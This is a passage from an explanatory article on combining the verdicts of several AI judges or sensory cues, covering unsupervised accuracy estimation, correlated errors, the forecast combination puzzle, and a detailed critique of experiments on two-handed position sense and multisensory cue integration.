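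For example, let judges A, B and C be right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The products of their edges are therefore 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve A and dividing by the third gives 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, the square of A's edge. A's edge is 0.8, and its accuracy is 90%. (Three judges that were wrong 90%, 80% and 70% of the time would agree equally often, so the developer also has to assume that most judges do better than guessing.)

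A procedure that Dawid and Skene introduced in 1979 reaches the same result by repeated guessing. As Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) describe in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, estimating each judge's accuracy would be easy if the developer knew the correct answers, and vice versa. So the procedure starts with a guess at the answers, uses it to estimate the accuracies, uses those to re-estimate the answers, and repeats.

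Suppose A, B and C give verdicts on 100 answers. All three agree on 51. A disagrees with the other two on 11, B on 15, and C on 23, as their true accuracies would lead one to expect. The developer begins by treating every majority verdict as correct. On that assumption, A is right 89 times, B 85 times and C 77 times.

The developer uses these accuracies to estimate how likely each majority is to be right. When C is alone, the two better judges, A and B, are 93% likely to be right. When A is alone, B and C are only 70% likely to be right. The developer then recounts each judge's correct answers, giving A 30% credit for each answer on which it stood alone and B and C 70% credit each. This recount produces new accuracies, and the developer repeats both steps with them.

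| Stage | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority treated as correct | 89% | 85% | 77% |
| After one revision | 87.8% | 82.4% | 72.4% |
| After two revisions | 87.9% | 81.7% | 71.0% |
| Final estimate | 90% | 80% | 70% |

By the end, a majority against A is only 51% likely to be right. Majority voting is still the best rule for these three judges, but the developer now knows that its verdicts on those 11 answers are barely better than chance, so those answers are good candidates for human review.

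This is a simplified version. The full procedure estimates each judge's accuracy separately on good and bad answers, so it can handle a judge that is lenient or severe. Parisi and colleagues warn that it can settle on a solution that small changes can't improve, even though a better one exists. The result can depend on the starting guess, and a majority vote is sometimes a poor starting guess.

Parisi and colleagues propose a spectral method that needs no first guess. The developer records each pass as +1 and each fail as −1, then computes the covariance of each pair of judges, which measures how much their verdicts vary together. When errors are independent, each covariance is the product of the two judges' edges and a constant that depends only on the share of good answers. Here the edge uses the average of a judge's accuracy on good answers and its accuracy on bad ones. The covariances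 therefore form a multiplication table of the judges' edges, scaled by that constant.

The developer first replaces each diagonal entry of this table, which is a judge's covariance with itself, with a value that fits the pattern. The table's leading eigenvector then gives the list up to a scale factor. For A, B and C, the list is 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. These numbers rank the judges and serve as their voting weights. They are close to the ideal log-odds weights for judges that are only slightly better than guessing, but they give too little weight to very good ones. A's vote counts twice as much as C's, when it should ideally count 2.6 times as much. Parisi and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fall short when one source is far better than the rest.

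A simulation tested the method on 100 classifiers, programs that sort items into two classes, using 600 items. The classifiers' accuracies ranged from 30% to 80%, so some were worse than guessing. The method ranked the best classifier first at least 80% of the time and in the top five more than 99% of the time. Further tests used 33 real algorithms and 17 datasets. Where errors were roughly independent, the Dawid-Skene procedure did about equally well whether it started from the spectral estimate or from a majority vote. On several datasets with many poor algorithms, starting from the spectral estimate avoided the bad results that came from starting with a majority vote.

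### When shared mistakes look like reliability

Two judges can agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake, and their verdicts alone do not show which. Suppose judge A is right 90% of the time, while judges B and C are each right 70% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A's errors are independent of theirs. B and C then agree on 79% of answers, compared with 58% if their errors were independent, and each agrees with A on 66%.

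Applying the formula to these three rates gives an accuracy of 71% for A and 88% for B and C. The Dawid-Skene procedure and the spectral method have the same solution, because three judges provide just enough information to determine three accuracies. The estimates fit the data perfectly, so no one could tell from the verdicts that the ranking is reversed. In this example, any correlation above about 0.19 reverses the ranking.

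A developer who used the estimated accuracies as log-odds weights would end up with a majority vote, which is right only 78% of the time, while A alone is right 90% of the time. If B and C were exact copies, the formula would give them an estimated accuracy of 100%.

Hand-checking ten answers on which B and C agree against A would probably be enough to expose the problem. The estimated accuracies imply that B and C are right on 96% of these answers, but they are right on only 25%. Ten answers picked at random would be less useful, since fewer than a quarter of all answers split this way.

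More judges also help, because there are then more pairs of judges than accuracies to estimate, so a shared error may show up as a poor fit. Parisi and colleagues study shared errors using what they call a cartel, a group of classifiers that all predict some target other than the truth. If that target is unrelated to the truth, the spectral method ignores the cartel as long as the other classifiers' squared edges add up to more than the cartel members' squared edges at predicting their own target. In their simulations, the method still combined the classifiers almost perfectly when 20% belonged to a cartel.

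But the condition favours groups that agree closely. An honest judge with 70% accuracy has a squared edge of 0.16, compared with 1 for a judge that always hits the cartel's target. By this formula, two judges that always give the same irrelevant verdict would outweigh twelve such honest judges. Two versions of the same AI model that both reward a confident tone could form a cartel by accident.

### What forecasters found

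Economists have faced the choice between equal and estimated weights for decades. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, credits Bates and Granger (1969) with the first general analysis of how to combine two forecasts. By 1989, a bibliography of the field had more than 200 entries. Estimated weights that should have been optimal often produced worse forecasts than a plain average, which Stock and Watson (2004) named the forecast combination puzzle.

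*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews the evidence, which covers many kinds of data. In a 1982 forecasting competition with 1,001 data series, a plain average beat the individual methods. In the M4 competition, which had 100,000 series, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. Timmermann, Genre and colleagues tested several combination methods on the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Few beat a plain average for economic growth or unemployment, though the evidence for improvement was stronger for inflation.

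Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute the puzzle to error in estimating the weights. They support this with simulations and a new look at one of Stock and Watson's studies, and they recommend ignoring the correlations between forecasts when estimating weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) summarises their results as showing that an estimated optimal weight can be further from the true optimum than a plain average is. Wallis notes that rival forecasts often have similar error variances, in which case equal weights may be better. The judges with errors of 10 and 11 fit this description, since unequal weights would improve the result little and take a lot of data to estimate.

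Changes over time can also make the weights less accurate. Hendry and Clements show that averaging may beat estimated weights when the process being forecast shifts and the forecasting models are wrong in different ways. A developer whose judges or tasks change after calibration has the same problem, and a larger calibration set from before the change won't solve it.

*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) replies that standard tests can miss even large differences between two weightings of the same forecasts, because random variation in the forecasts can hide the effect of the weights. In the essay example, a developer would need nearly 1,000 marked essays for an 80% chance of detecting that the ideal weights beat a plain average. Failing to find a benefit on a few hundred items is therefore weak evidence that weighting has none, though it is reasonable evidence that the benefit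 is small. Smith and Wallis similarly found that the average's advantage in the Stock and Watson example had no practical significance.

Learned weights succeed when there is enough data to learn them. The second-place method in the M4 forecasting competition combined nine methods, using weights that it predicted from 42 features of each time series. It was trained to predict these weights on many series at once, instead of estimating them separately from each series' short history. The equivalent for AI judges would be to pool calibration data from many tasks and learn which kinds of answer each judge handles well.

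### What happens when people judge together

*Optimally interacting minds* tested how people make joint decisions when they have to work out how much to trust each other. Two people watched a pair of displays, each shown for less than a tenth of a second, and each person said which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. If they disagreed, they discussed it and gave a joint answer. The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, or how sharply their answers responded to differences in contrast.

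In the first experiment, 15 pairs of people with similar sensitivity did better together than their better member did alone. In the second, the researchers added noise to the displays of 11 pairs without telling them, sometimes for one person and sometimes for both. Pairs still gained when both members had the same amount of noise. When only one had noise, pairs showed no reliable gain on average, and most did worse than their better member if the weaker one had less than about 40% of the better one's sensitivity. They apparently shared how confident they felt and gave the weaker member's confidence too much weight.

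Two further experiments tested separately what people learn from a track record and what they learn by talking. In one, 14 pairs saw each other's choices and received the correct answer after every trial, but could not discuss their confidence. They did no better than their better member, which is also the theoretical limit when two people share only their verdicts. In the other, 11 pairs could talk but never learned whether they were right, and they did better than their better member. In these experiments, sharing confidence on each item helped more than a record of past accuracy.

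A compromise is to average a few good sources equally, which requires less precise information than weighting them. Mannes, Soll and Larrick argue for averaging three to six well-chosen experts in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (2012), using four studies with experimental and archival data. Their later article, *The wisdom of select crowds* (2014), notes that an average is often more accurate than the person the group considers most knowledgeable. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues describe a similar result in forecasting from a 2019 study by Kourentzes and colleagues, who ranked methods by past performance and discarded those below a sharp drop in performance. Across four datasets, averaging the remaining methods beat both choosing a single method and combining them all.

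An invented panel of nine judges with independent errors shows why this can work. Three judges have errors of 10, 12 and 14 points, and the other six have errors of 30. The best judge alone has an error of 10, compared with 8.5 for a plain average of all nine and 7.0 for a plain average of the three good ones. Perfect weights would reduce the error to 5.9, but the developer would need to know each judge's true error to set them. With only 20 calibration essays, the developer could almost always separate the three good judges from the six poor ones, but would have about a one-in-five chance of ranking the best two in the wrong order.

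Selecting judges on accuracy alone isn't enough, because the three most accurate may be near-copies of each other. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2020) remove forecasts that do worse than a simple benchmark, then exclude pairs whose errors are highly correlated (a method also described by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues). A developer with labelled items can apply both tests to AI judges. Without labels, the developer can't tell whether two judges agree because they are both right.

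## The experiment on two-handed position sense

When someone holds a golf club or tennis racquet in both hands, both arms send the brain signals about its position. Wong and colleagues tested how people use these two sets of signals. The figures come from their 2013 preprint because the abstract of the 2014 journal version contains none.

### How the test worked

The 37 participants, all right-handed, sat in the dark with their eyes closed and held the handle of a robot that moved in a horizontal plane just below shoulder height. An air sled supported the arm, straps held the trunk still, and participants kept their arm muscles relaxed so that only the robot moved the arm.

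On each trial, the robot took the hand to a reference position 18 cm in front of the body and held it there for two seconds. It then moved the hand to one side, by about 14 cm but varying from trial to trial, and brought it back to a second position. The participant said whether this second position was left or right of the reference. The detour prevented participants from answering just by feeling which way the hand had moved from the reference.

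The second position was either the reference itself or a point 6.7, 13.3 or 30 mm to one side of it. Each test had 74 trials, with the fewest at 30 mm, where the researchers expected almost no mistakes. Everyone took the test with the left hand, the right hand and both hands, in an order that varied between people. In the two-handed test, participants interleaved their fingers so that neither hand gripped the handle more directly than the other.

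For each test, Wong and colleagues plotted how often the person answered "right" against the true position, then fitted an S-shaped curve to measure the person's bias and acuity. The bias is the position where the curve crosses 50%, so the person is equally likely to answer left or right. The acuity is the distance from there to the position where the curve reaches 84%. On a bell curve, 84% of values lie below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so the acuity is the standard deviation of the person's errors, and a smaller number means more precise judgment. For a person with the average left-hand results, the curve crosses 50% at 3.2 mm to the right of the reference and 84% at 15.4 mm, so the bias is 3.2 mm and the acuity is 12.2 mm.

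### What the researchers measured

| Test | Bias (mm) | Acuity (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Right hand | −1.18 ± 0.41 | 10.92 ± 0.55 |
| Left hand | 3.19 ± 0.36 | 12.23 ± 0.51 |
| Both hands | 0.60 ± 0.34 | 10.15 ± 0.52 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, which indicate how much each average would vary if the researchers repeated the experiment with other people.

The left hand had to be about 3 mm to the right of the reference to feel level with it, so people felt it too far to the left. They felt the right hand slightly too far to the right. Three members of the team had seen this pattern before, in Wilson, Wong and Gribble (2010), *Mapping Proprioception across a 2D Horizontal Workspace*. In both experiments of *Mapping Proprioception across a 2D Horizontal Workspace*, the average errors had these directions at all nine locations tested. In the 2013 experiment, the three biases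 differed reliably from one another, with p-values below 0.001. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.)

The evidence on acuity is weaker. An overall comparison of the three tests gave p = 0.066, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. In follow-up comparisons, acuity was better with two hands than with the left hand alone, but the preprint reports no reliable advantage over the right hand alone.

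If the two hands' errors were independent, the ideal weights would be 56% on the right hand and 44% on the left, giving a combined acuity of 8.15 mm. A plain average would give 8.20 mm. Ideal weighting would therefore have improved on the right hand alone by 2.77 mm, whereas the observed improvement was 0.77 mm.

### The six models

Wong and colleagues compared six accounts of how people sense position with two hands. For each account, they used every participant's one-handed results to predict that participant's two-handed results, then tested whether the average prediction differed from the average result.

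Two of the models combine independent signals, one with ideal weights (the maximum-likelihood rule) and the other with equal weights. A third uses ideal weights but allows the hands' errors to be correlated, with the correlation set to 0.33 to fit the data. The fourth uses only the hand with better acuity. In the last two, people switch between hands from trial to trial, either at random or with a higher chance of using the more reliable hand.

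The table shows the predictions for acuity, which was 10.15 mm in the two-handed test. The last column gives the predictions recalculated from the group averages, assuming the right hand was everyone's better hand.

| Model | Prediction in the preprint (mm) | p-value | From group averages (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal weights, independent | 5.85 | < 0.0001 | 8.15 |
| Equal weights, independent | 7.89 | < 0.0001 | 8.20 |
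| Ideal weights, correlation 0.33 | 9.00 | 0.031 | 9.38 |
| Better hand only | 10.14 | 0.97 | 10.92 |
| Random switching | 9.04 | 0.031 | 11.8 |
| Switching by reliability | 8.62 | 0.0045 | 11.7 |

Only the better-hand model predicts an average acuity statistically indistinguishable from the observed one, which is the main evidence for the conclusion that people ignore the weaker hand. The average bias does not help to choose between the models, because their predictions range from 0.36 to 1.05 mm and none differs reliably from the observed 0.60 mm.

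The two p-values of 0.031 are weak evidence, because testing six models gives chance six opportunities to produce a low p-value. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which would lower it from 0.05 to about 0.008. (For the correlated model, the preprint's text gives 0.031 but its table gives less than 0.001. The text is more plausible, because this model misses the observed acuity by almost the same distance as random switching does.)

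### Predictions that don't add up

Some of the preprint's predictions do not follow from its own formulas. The clearest case is the 5.85 mm error it predicts for ideal weights when the two hands' errors are independent. A correlation of 0.33 can increase the ideal error by at most 15%, so if the correlated prediction of 9.00 mm is right, the independent prediction must be at least 7.8 mm. The averages for each hand and for the better hand also imply that it can't exceed 8.0 mm. The prediction of 7.89 mm for equal weights is also slightly too low, because the group averages give 8.20 mm and calculating it person by person can only raise that figure.

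These errors exaggerate how far people fell short of the ideal, but correcting them does not remove the shortfall. The p-values for the other models imply a standard error of about 0.5 mm for the difference between a predicted and an observed average. A corrected prediction of about 7.9 mm would still be more than four standard errors below the observed 10.15 mm. People therefore did not combine information from the two hands as if the hands were independent sources with the measured acuities.

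The switching predictions have a more serious problem. Someone who switches between hands sometimes uses the worse one, and the difference in bias between the hands adds further variation to the answers. Switching should therefore produce acuity no better than that of the better hand, but the preprint's predictions are clearly better than that. Both switching models were rejected because they predicted judgments more precise than those observed. Corrected predictions of 11.7 or 11.8 mm would probably lead to rejection too, but because they are less precise than the observed judgments.

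Wong and colleagues also say that allowing for correlation has no effect on the combined bias. This is true only if the weights stay the same, and the ideal weights change with the correlation. Based on the group averages, a correlation of 0.33 raises the right hand's ideal weight from 56% to 58% and lowers the combined bias from 0.76 to 0.64 mm. These changes are too small to matter in this experiment, but they grow with the correlation. At a correlation of 0.89, all the weight goes to the right hand and the combined bias is −1.18 mm.

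Finally, the researchers fitted a separate correlation for each person. The model still predicted better acuity than they observed (p = 0.034), which they took as further evidence against combining. But the ideal combination is never worse than the better source, whatever the correlation. The model can therefore fit everyone exactly except people who did worse with two hands than with their better hand, for whom it always predicts better acuity than they showed. Even a few such people make the average prediction better than the average result, and noisy measurements are bound to produce some.

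### Did people really ignore the weaker hand?

A p-value of 0.97 means that the data are compatible with the better-hand model, not that the model is 97% likely to be true or that other models fit badly. If this comparison also has a standard error of about 0.5 mm, the data are compatible with anything from a gain of about 1 mm over the better hand to a loss of about 1 mm. Ideal combining of independent signals would bring a gain of about 2.2 mm on the preprint's figures, so the test could have missed a gain nearly half that size.

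The researchers also took the smaller of two noisy measurements as the acuity of each person's better hand. That value tends to be too small, just as the best-scoring judge on a calibration set tends to look better than it is. The two-handed acuity was not selected for being low, so the comparison is biased against finding a gain from the second hand.

The size of this effect depends on how noisy the measurements are. With these positions and numbers of trials, the standard error of one person's acuity is about 22%, or roughly 2.5 mm, according to standard statistical theory. That is about twice the average difference between the hands.

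Suppose, as an extreme case, that everyone's right hand was truly better than their left by exactly the average difference of 1.3 mm. With this much noise, the left hand would appear better in about a third of people. The smaller of the two measured acuities would average about 10.0 mm, close to the 10.14 mm that Wong and colleagues report, even though the right hand's true acuity was 10.92 mm. Each person's hands would appear to differ by about 3.1 mm on average, compared with the 2.9 mm implied by the preprint's averages. Noise could therefore account for nearly all the apparent variation in which hand is better and by how much.

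In this limiting case, the two-handed acuity of 10.15 mm is a real gain of 0.77 mm over the better hand, more than a quarter of what ideal combining would achieve. The biases also become informative. If people followed the better hand, the right, the two-handed bias would be −1.18 mm, but it was 0.60 mm. Wong and colleagues conclude from the biases that people do not all rely on the right hand or all on the left. The observed bias is 41% of the way from the right hand's to the left hand's, compared with 44% under ideal weights for independent signals.

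People probably do differ somewhat in which hand is better, so the truth is likely less extreme. But the better-hand model can explain why the two-handed bias falls between the other two only if those differences are real.

The preprint's count of better hands adds to the doubt. In that count, 22 of the 37 participants had their best acuity with the left hand, although the right hand was better on average. Both can be true, but only if those 22 people were better with the left hand by about 1.3 mm on average and the other 15 were better with the right by about 5.2 mm. A count of 22 for the right hand would be easier to reconcile with the averages. It would also bring the expected bias closer to the better-hand model's prediction of 0.36 mm. If acuity is unrelated to bias, the average bias would be about 0.6 mm with 22 people using the right hand and 15 using the left, compared with about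 1.4 mm if the numbers were the other way round.

Researchers could learn more from the same kind of data by identifying each person's better hand from half of the one-handed trials and measuring its acuity on the other half, which would remove the advantage of picking the smaller number. They could also compare the two-handed biases of people whose left hand is better with those of people whose right hand is better. The two groups' biases should differ by about 4.4 mm if everyone follows the better hand, but by only about 1 mm if people use the ideal weights for independent signals. Misidentifying some people's better hand would shrink both differences. The preprint plots each participant's predicted and observed bias but reports only tests of the averages.

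### Why people might fall short

Wong and colleagues suggest that people may have little experience with this task. They cite evidence that, without practice, people do not combine several sources of visual information optimally when finding their way. The task was unusual because participants sat with relaxed arms and could not see the handle, whereas people who swing a racquet use their muscles and see the result. According to the preprint, most participants did only one practice block of 20 trials, to make sure they understood the instructions. If the explanation is right, more practice should help, but nobody has shown this from these data.

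Another possibility is that the two hands' signals are correlated because they share the torso or nerve pathways. Ignoring the weaker hand would be ideal only if the correlation equaled the ratio of the better hand's acuity to the weaker hand's. That ratio is about 0.89 (10.92/12.23) using the group averages, and about 0.78 using the preprint's averages for each person's better and worse hand. Both are more than twice the fitted correlation of 0.33.

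A weaker correlation could still explain the observed acuity if participants used both hands. With the group averages, ideal combining would give the observed 10.15 mm at a correlation of about 0.57. It would put 63% of the weight on the right hand and give a combined bias of 0.44 mm, well within the uncertainty of the observed 0.60 mm. So ideal combining of fairly strongly correlated signals fits the group averages about as well as the better-hand model does.

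The fitted value of 0.33 doesn't rule this out, because the researchers inferred the correlation from noisy individual acuities and the same two-handed results that the model was supposed to explain. They acknowledge that measuring it directly would be better but difficult. People would have to report the positions of both hands at once on each trial, and it is unclear whether they can do that accurately, or whether such reports would reveal how the errors vary together.

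Memory is one plausible source of shared error, because on every trial the participant had to remember the reference position while the robot moved the hand away and back. Errors in that memory affect the answer in all three tests, and a second hand may do little to reduce them. If memory and decision-making added errors with a standard deviation of 8.7 mm to every test, and the two hands' signals were otherwise combined ideally, two-handed acuity would be 10.15 mm. This assumption is mathematically equivalent to the correlation of 0.57. It implies that nearly two-thirds of the variance in the right-hand test came from something other than sensing the hand's position, which may be too much.

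Paying attention to two hands might also reduce precision. In *Bimanual proprioceptive performance differs for right- and left-handed individuals* (2013), people were worse at telling movements apart with two hands than with one. If using both hands added independent noise of about 6 mm, a person who combined the signals ideally would still have an acuity of 10.15 mm. The experiment can't distinguish this from ignoring the weaker hand, because both predict the same acuity.

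Wong and colleagues consider another objection, that their test relies too much on conscious judgment. Some researchers think vision has separate systems for perceiving objects and for guiding action. If position sense is divided in the same way, people might combine information from the two arms well when they reach or swing but badly when they answer questions. Wong and colleagues doubt this, citing a study of vibrations on the skin in which a model with a single sequence of processing fitted people's responses better than a model with two parallel systems. That study concerned touch, so it is only indirect evidence about the sense of arm position.

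### What this means for combining sources

Even if people did ignore their weaker hand, the experiment is no evidence that they were right to, because it had no condition in which people combined the two hands properly and did worse. Uncertainty about each hand's reliability wouldn't justify it either, because a plain average doesn't require knowing the reliabilities and, if the hands' errors were independent, would have been almost as good as the ideal weighting. Wong and colleagues mention studies suggesting that the motor system often misjudges how variable its own movements are, which could make the ideal weights hard to find.

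Ignoring the weaker hand could be justified if the two hands' errors were strongly correlated or if using both hands had a serious drawback. Such drawbacks matter less for AI judges. A developer can score each answer separately with each judge and then combine the scores with simple arithmetic, so a second judge takes more money and time but does not make the first one less accurate. The correlation is also easier to measure than it was for Wong and colleagues, because every judge can score the same calibration items and the developer can see directly whether they make the same mistakes.

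The shared-error explanation applies most directly to AI judges. If several judges compare answers with the same wrong reference solution, they share an error, much as two hands do when both are compared with a misremembered starting point. The developer might see little improvement from adding a judge, even though each judge reads the answers well and the weights are ideal. Correcting the reference solution would remove the error, but switching to the best judge alone would not.

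## Other experiments on how the brain combines cues

In the best-known experiments on sight, touch and hearing, people seemed to use both cues and weight them roughly by reliability, rather than ignore the less reliable one. Some of that evidence is weaker than it looks, as is some of the evidence that people fail to combine cues.

### The classic experiments

In 2002, Ernst and Banks asked four people to judge the height of a bar by sight, by touch, and by both. They added visual noise to make sight less reliable. *Suboptimal human multisensory cue combination* (Arnold, Petrie and colleagues, 2019) reports that people's average precision with both senses was close to what ideal weighting predicts. *Experimentally disambiguating models of sensory cue integration* (Scarfe, 2022) gives the typical error by touch as about 4.9 mm for a bar of about 55 mm. If sight were equally precise, ideal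 weighting would reduce the error to about 3.4 mm.

Two years later, Alais and Burr tested how people locate a flash and a sound presented together. Sight usually dominates, which is why a ventriloquist's voice seems to come from the dummy. Alais and Burr showed that hearing dominates if the visual cue is poor enough. According to Arnold and colleagues, all six people in one of their experiments were more accurate with both cues than with either alone. Two did better than ideal weighting predicts and four did worse, so the group's average was close to the prediction. Nobody can beat an ideal combination, so the two high results must come from measurement error or a wrong assumption in the model. In another experiment, only the most experienced of three participants matched the prediction.

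### When one cue is much better than the other

When one cue is much more reliable than the other, ideal weighting is hard to distinguish from following the better cue, and the same is true of judges. Ernst and Banks used four levels of visual noise, and Scarfe finds that only one of them, where sight and touch were nearly equally reliable, clearly separates the two strategies. He adds that Ernst and Banks reported no statistical test of the difference.

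Scarfe simulated participants who always combined the cues ideally, to see how often an experiment could tell the strategies apart. Guidelines in the field recommend about 150 trials per measurement and cues whose errors differ by no more than a factor of two. With four participants, 150 trials per measurement and errors that differed by a factor of two, a researcher could rule out the better-cue strategy only about a quarter of the time.

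A good fit between predictions and results doesn't show that people combine cues optimally either. Researchers often report fit as the share of the variation between participants that a model explains. In three studies that Scarfe cites, all of which concluded that people combine cues optimally, the median was 53%. In his largest simulations, the correct model typically explained 70% to 80% of the variation, but the wrong model explained about as much.

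*Optimality of multisensory integration while compensating for uncertain visual target information* shows the same difficulty in real data. People reached for targets using a visual cue, a vibration on the skin, or both. The experimenters compared each person's reaches using both cues to their reaches using only their better cue. Reaches using both cues were less variable only at the highest of four levels of visual uncertainty. At the other levels, people may have ignored the weaker cue, or combining the cues may have offered little benefit.

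Researchers can tell the strategies apart more easily by making the cues disagree slightly. If a bar looks 58 mm high and feels 52 mm high, a person who follows one cue will answer 58 or 52, while a person who averages the two will answer something in between.

Experiments on touch from 2025 show how much this helps. People judged the size of a coin-like disk held between finger and thumb, using the gap between the fingers and the dents the edge made in the skin. With round disks, ideal weighting best fitted the judgments of eight of the 12 people, but the average probability that these eight were using it was only 56%. The researchers then tested 11 other people with oval pieces whose width matched one size of disk and whose edges matched another. Ideal weighting best fitted the judgments of ten, with an average probability of 98%, and the other person relied on the gap alone. The comparison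 included only ideal weighting, a plain average and the best cue, so it didn't rule out people switching between cues.

### Comparing people with the wrong cue

Even a clear gain over a single cue may not be real. Scheller and Nardini screened 45 studies published between 2002 and 2022 and found that 80% compared performance with both cues against performance with the cue that was best for the group, when they should have used the cue that was best for each person.

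Suppose, as in one of their examples, that 18 people each have one cue three times as precise as the other, and that everyone follows only their better cue. Sight is better for 13 people and hearing for five. If the better cue's error is 10 and the worse cue's is 30, the group's average error is 15.6 with sight alone, 24.4 with hearing alone and 10 when both are available. A researcher who compares 10 with 15.6 would think that combining the cues had greatly reduced the error, although nobody combined them. The results would also look nearly optimal, because ideal weighting would give an error of 9.5.

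Scheller and Nardini simulated these 18 people with some measurement noise. The false gain over the group's best cue was statistically significant (p = 0.003), while the comparison with each person's best cue correctly showed no gain (p = 0.388). In the worst conditions they simulated, the group comparison produced a false finding every time. The problem disappears if the same cue is better for everyone. They classify Ernst and Banks as using the group's best cue, and Alais and Burr as using each person's.

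A developer can make this mistake with AI judges. If one judge is best at grading code and another at grading essays, using each for its own task will beat using the best overall judge for both, without combining any scores. To test whether combining scores helps, the developer has to compare the panel with the best judge on each task.

The recommended comparison has the opposite weakness of making a real gain from combining cues harder to see. As in the two-handed experiment, the cue that performs better in the data does so partly by chance.

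### A failure to combine sight and hearing?

Arnold and colleagues used this stricter comparison. In their first experiment, 20 people, including two of the researchers, judged whether a flash, a sound or both had moved left or right between two presentations. In the second, nine people judged which of two flickering lights, two pulsing sounds or two light-and-sound combinations had the faster rhythm. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each person's sight and hearing would be about equally accurate. The last row of the table is calculated from the group averages.

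| Correct answers | Location | Rhythm |
|---|---|---|
| Sight alone | 65% | 73% |
| Hearing alone | 64% | 70% |
| Average of the two senses | 65% | 71% |
| Each person's better sense | 67% | 73% |
| Both together | 69% | 75% |
| Ideal weighting | 70% | 79% |

People did reliably better with both cues than they did on average with a single sense, but not reliably better than with their better sense. Arnold and colleagues conclude that there was no evidence of an advantage from having both cues. They also write that people did worse with both cues than with their better sense, although the average with both cues was two points higher in each experiment.

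Chance explains most or all of the better sense's lead over the average. Each person made 240 judgments of each kind in the location experiment, so each score has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If a person's two senses are equally accurate, the higher score will exceed their real accuracy by about 1.7 points on average. In the rhythm experiment, with 90 judgments of each kind, it will exceed it by about 2.7 points. The actual leads were about two points. People's scores for the two senses also differed by about as much as chance would produce. The average is the fairer standard for senses matched this closely, and people beat it by about four points in both experiments.

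In the location experiment, when the flash and the sound moved in opposite directions, people followed sight 57.5% of the time and hearing 42.5%, although the two senses were equally accurate. A weighted average with about 69% of the weight on sight would produce this split. It would also make 69% of answers correct when the cues agreed, which matches the observed rate, whereas using only one sense on each trial would make about 65% correct. So these people may well have combined the cues but put too much weight on sight.

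Arnold and colleagues favour the explanation that people follow whichever sense gives the stronger signal on each trial. This would be like following the most confident judge on each item, which requires no knowledge of the judges' past accuracy. From the group averages, this explanation predicts 68% for location and 76% for rhythm. It fits the rhythm results better than ideal weighting does, but the location results fall midway between the two predictions.

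*Internal biases are linked to disrupted cue combination in children and adults* (Negen, Slater and colleagues, 2022) lists five similar studies that did not find the gain Alais and Burr reported, including the one by Arnold and colleagues.

### Do the weights follow reliability?

People can use two cues without weighting them by reliability. Mikula, Gaveau and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Learned rather than online relative weighting of visual-proprioceptive sensory cues*. People locate their hands by both sight and feel, and they may feel the position of one hand more precisely than the other. Suppose sight has a typical error of 18 mm, and feel has one of 12 mm for one hand and 24 mm for the other. The ideal weight on feel is then 69% for the more precise hand and 36% for the other.

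Sixteen people looked at one hand through prisms that shifted the view by up to 10 degrees, then reached for a target once they could no longer see the hand. Someone who located the hand entirely by sight would aim almost correctly, because the prisms shifted the hand and the target together, but someone who located it entirely by feel would miss by the full shift. The size of the miss measures how much weight the person gave each sense.

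The average weight on feel was 55% for the left hand and 54% for the right. Individual weights ranged from 37% to 94%, but each person's two hands had very similar weights (correlation 0.94). The precision of the two hands, which the researchers measured in separate tests, showed no such correlation, and differences in precision between a person's hands did not predict differences in weight. Mikula and colleagues conclude that people learn one weight for each sense and apply it to both hands.

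This conclusion depends on how accurately they measured each hand's precision, because noisy measurements would hide a real relationship. They counted a person's hands as different if the gap in precision was larger than its standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in about a third of people. When people judged a hand's position without reaching, eight of the 16 had a gap that large, which is only weak evidence of real differences. When they reached for one hand with the other, 13 did, so many of those differences were probably real.

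The weight on feel fell from about 60% in slower reaches to about 44% in faster ones, for both hands. *Sensory reweighting in targeted reaching* also reports that the weights people gave to sight and feel matched those that minimise the variance of the combined estimate. Most people in that study could change their weights by conscious effort, but seeing a history of errors was not enough to do so. *Humans optimally integrate vision and proprioception during continuous movement* extends the case for ideal weighting to people using one hand to follow a moving cursor, their other hand as a machine moved it, or both.

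Serwe, Drewing and Trommershäuser (2009), in *Combination of noisy directional visual and proprioceptive information*, propose that people judging direction used only one cue on each trial, choosing sight or feel with a probability that depended on each cue's reliability. Over many trials, the average answer would be the same as under ideal weighting, so experiments that measure weights from average errors, such as the prism experiment, cannot distinguish this switching from ideal weighting.

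Precision can show whether people average two cues or switch between them, using one cue at a time and choosing each with probability proportional to its reliability. If the cues agree on average, switching in this way produces an error √2 times that of the ideal weighted average. With cue errors of 10 and 12, the switching error is 10.9, which is worse than using the better cue alone. A developer who picks one judge at random for each item, choosing the more reliable judge more often, would therefore waste what they know about the judges' reliability.

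### How one arm affects the other

Other experiments on two arms also make it unlikely that people simply discard one arm's signals. In *On the bimanual integration of proprioceptive information* (2015), experimenters moved one or both of a person's hands, and the person pointed a head-mounted laser at the felt position of one fingertip. People tended to feel the fingertip too far from the body's midline. Moving both hands together reduced this bias, though not in expert dancers. When people held a single handle, their two hands gave two estimates of one position, but in this experiment they did not. The improvement was also in bias, while Wong and colleagues had looked for a gain in precision.

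*Proprioceptive Interaction between the Two Arms in a Single-Arm Pointing Task* (Kigawa, Izumizaki and colleagues, 2015) used an illusion to show that one arm can change the felt position of the other. Vibrating the biceps makes a still elbow feel straighter than it is. Ten men, with their forearms hidden from view, told an experimenter when a visible paddle matched the angle of their right forearm.

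| Left arm's position | Illusion, right arm vibrated | Illusion, both arms vibrated |
|---|---|---|
| In front, parallel to the right arm | 11.9° | 9.5° |
| Turned out to the side | 12.6° | 12.1° |

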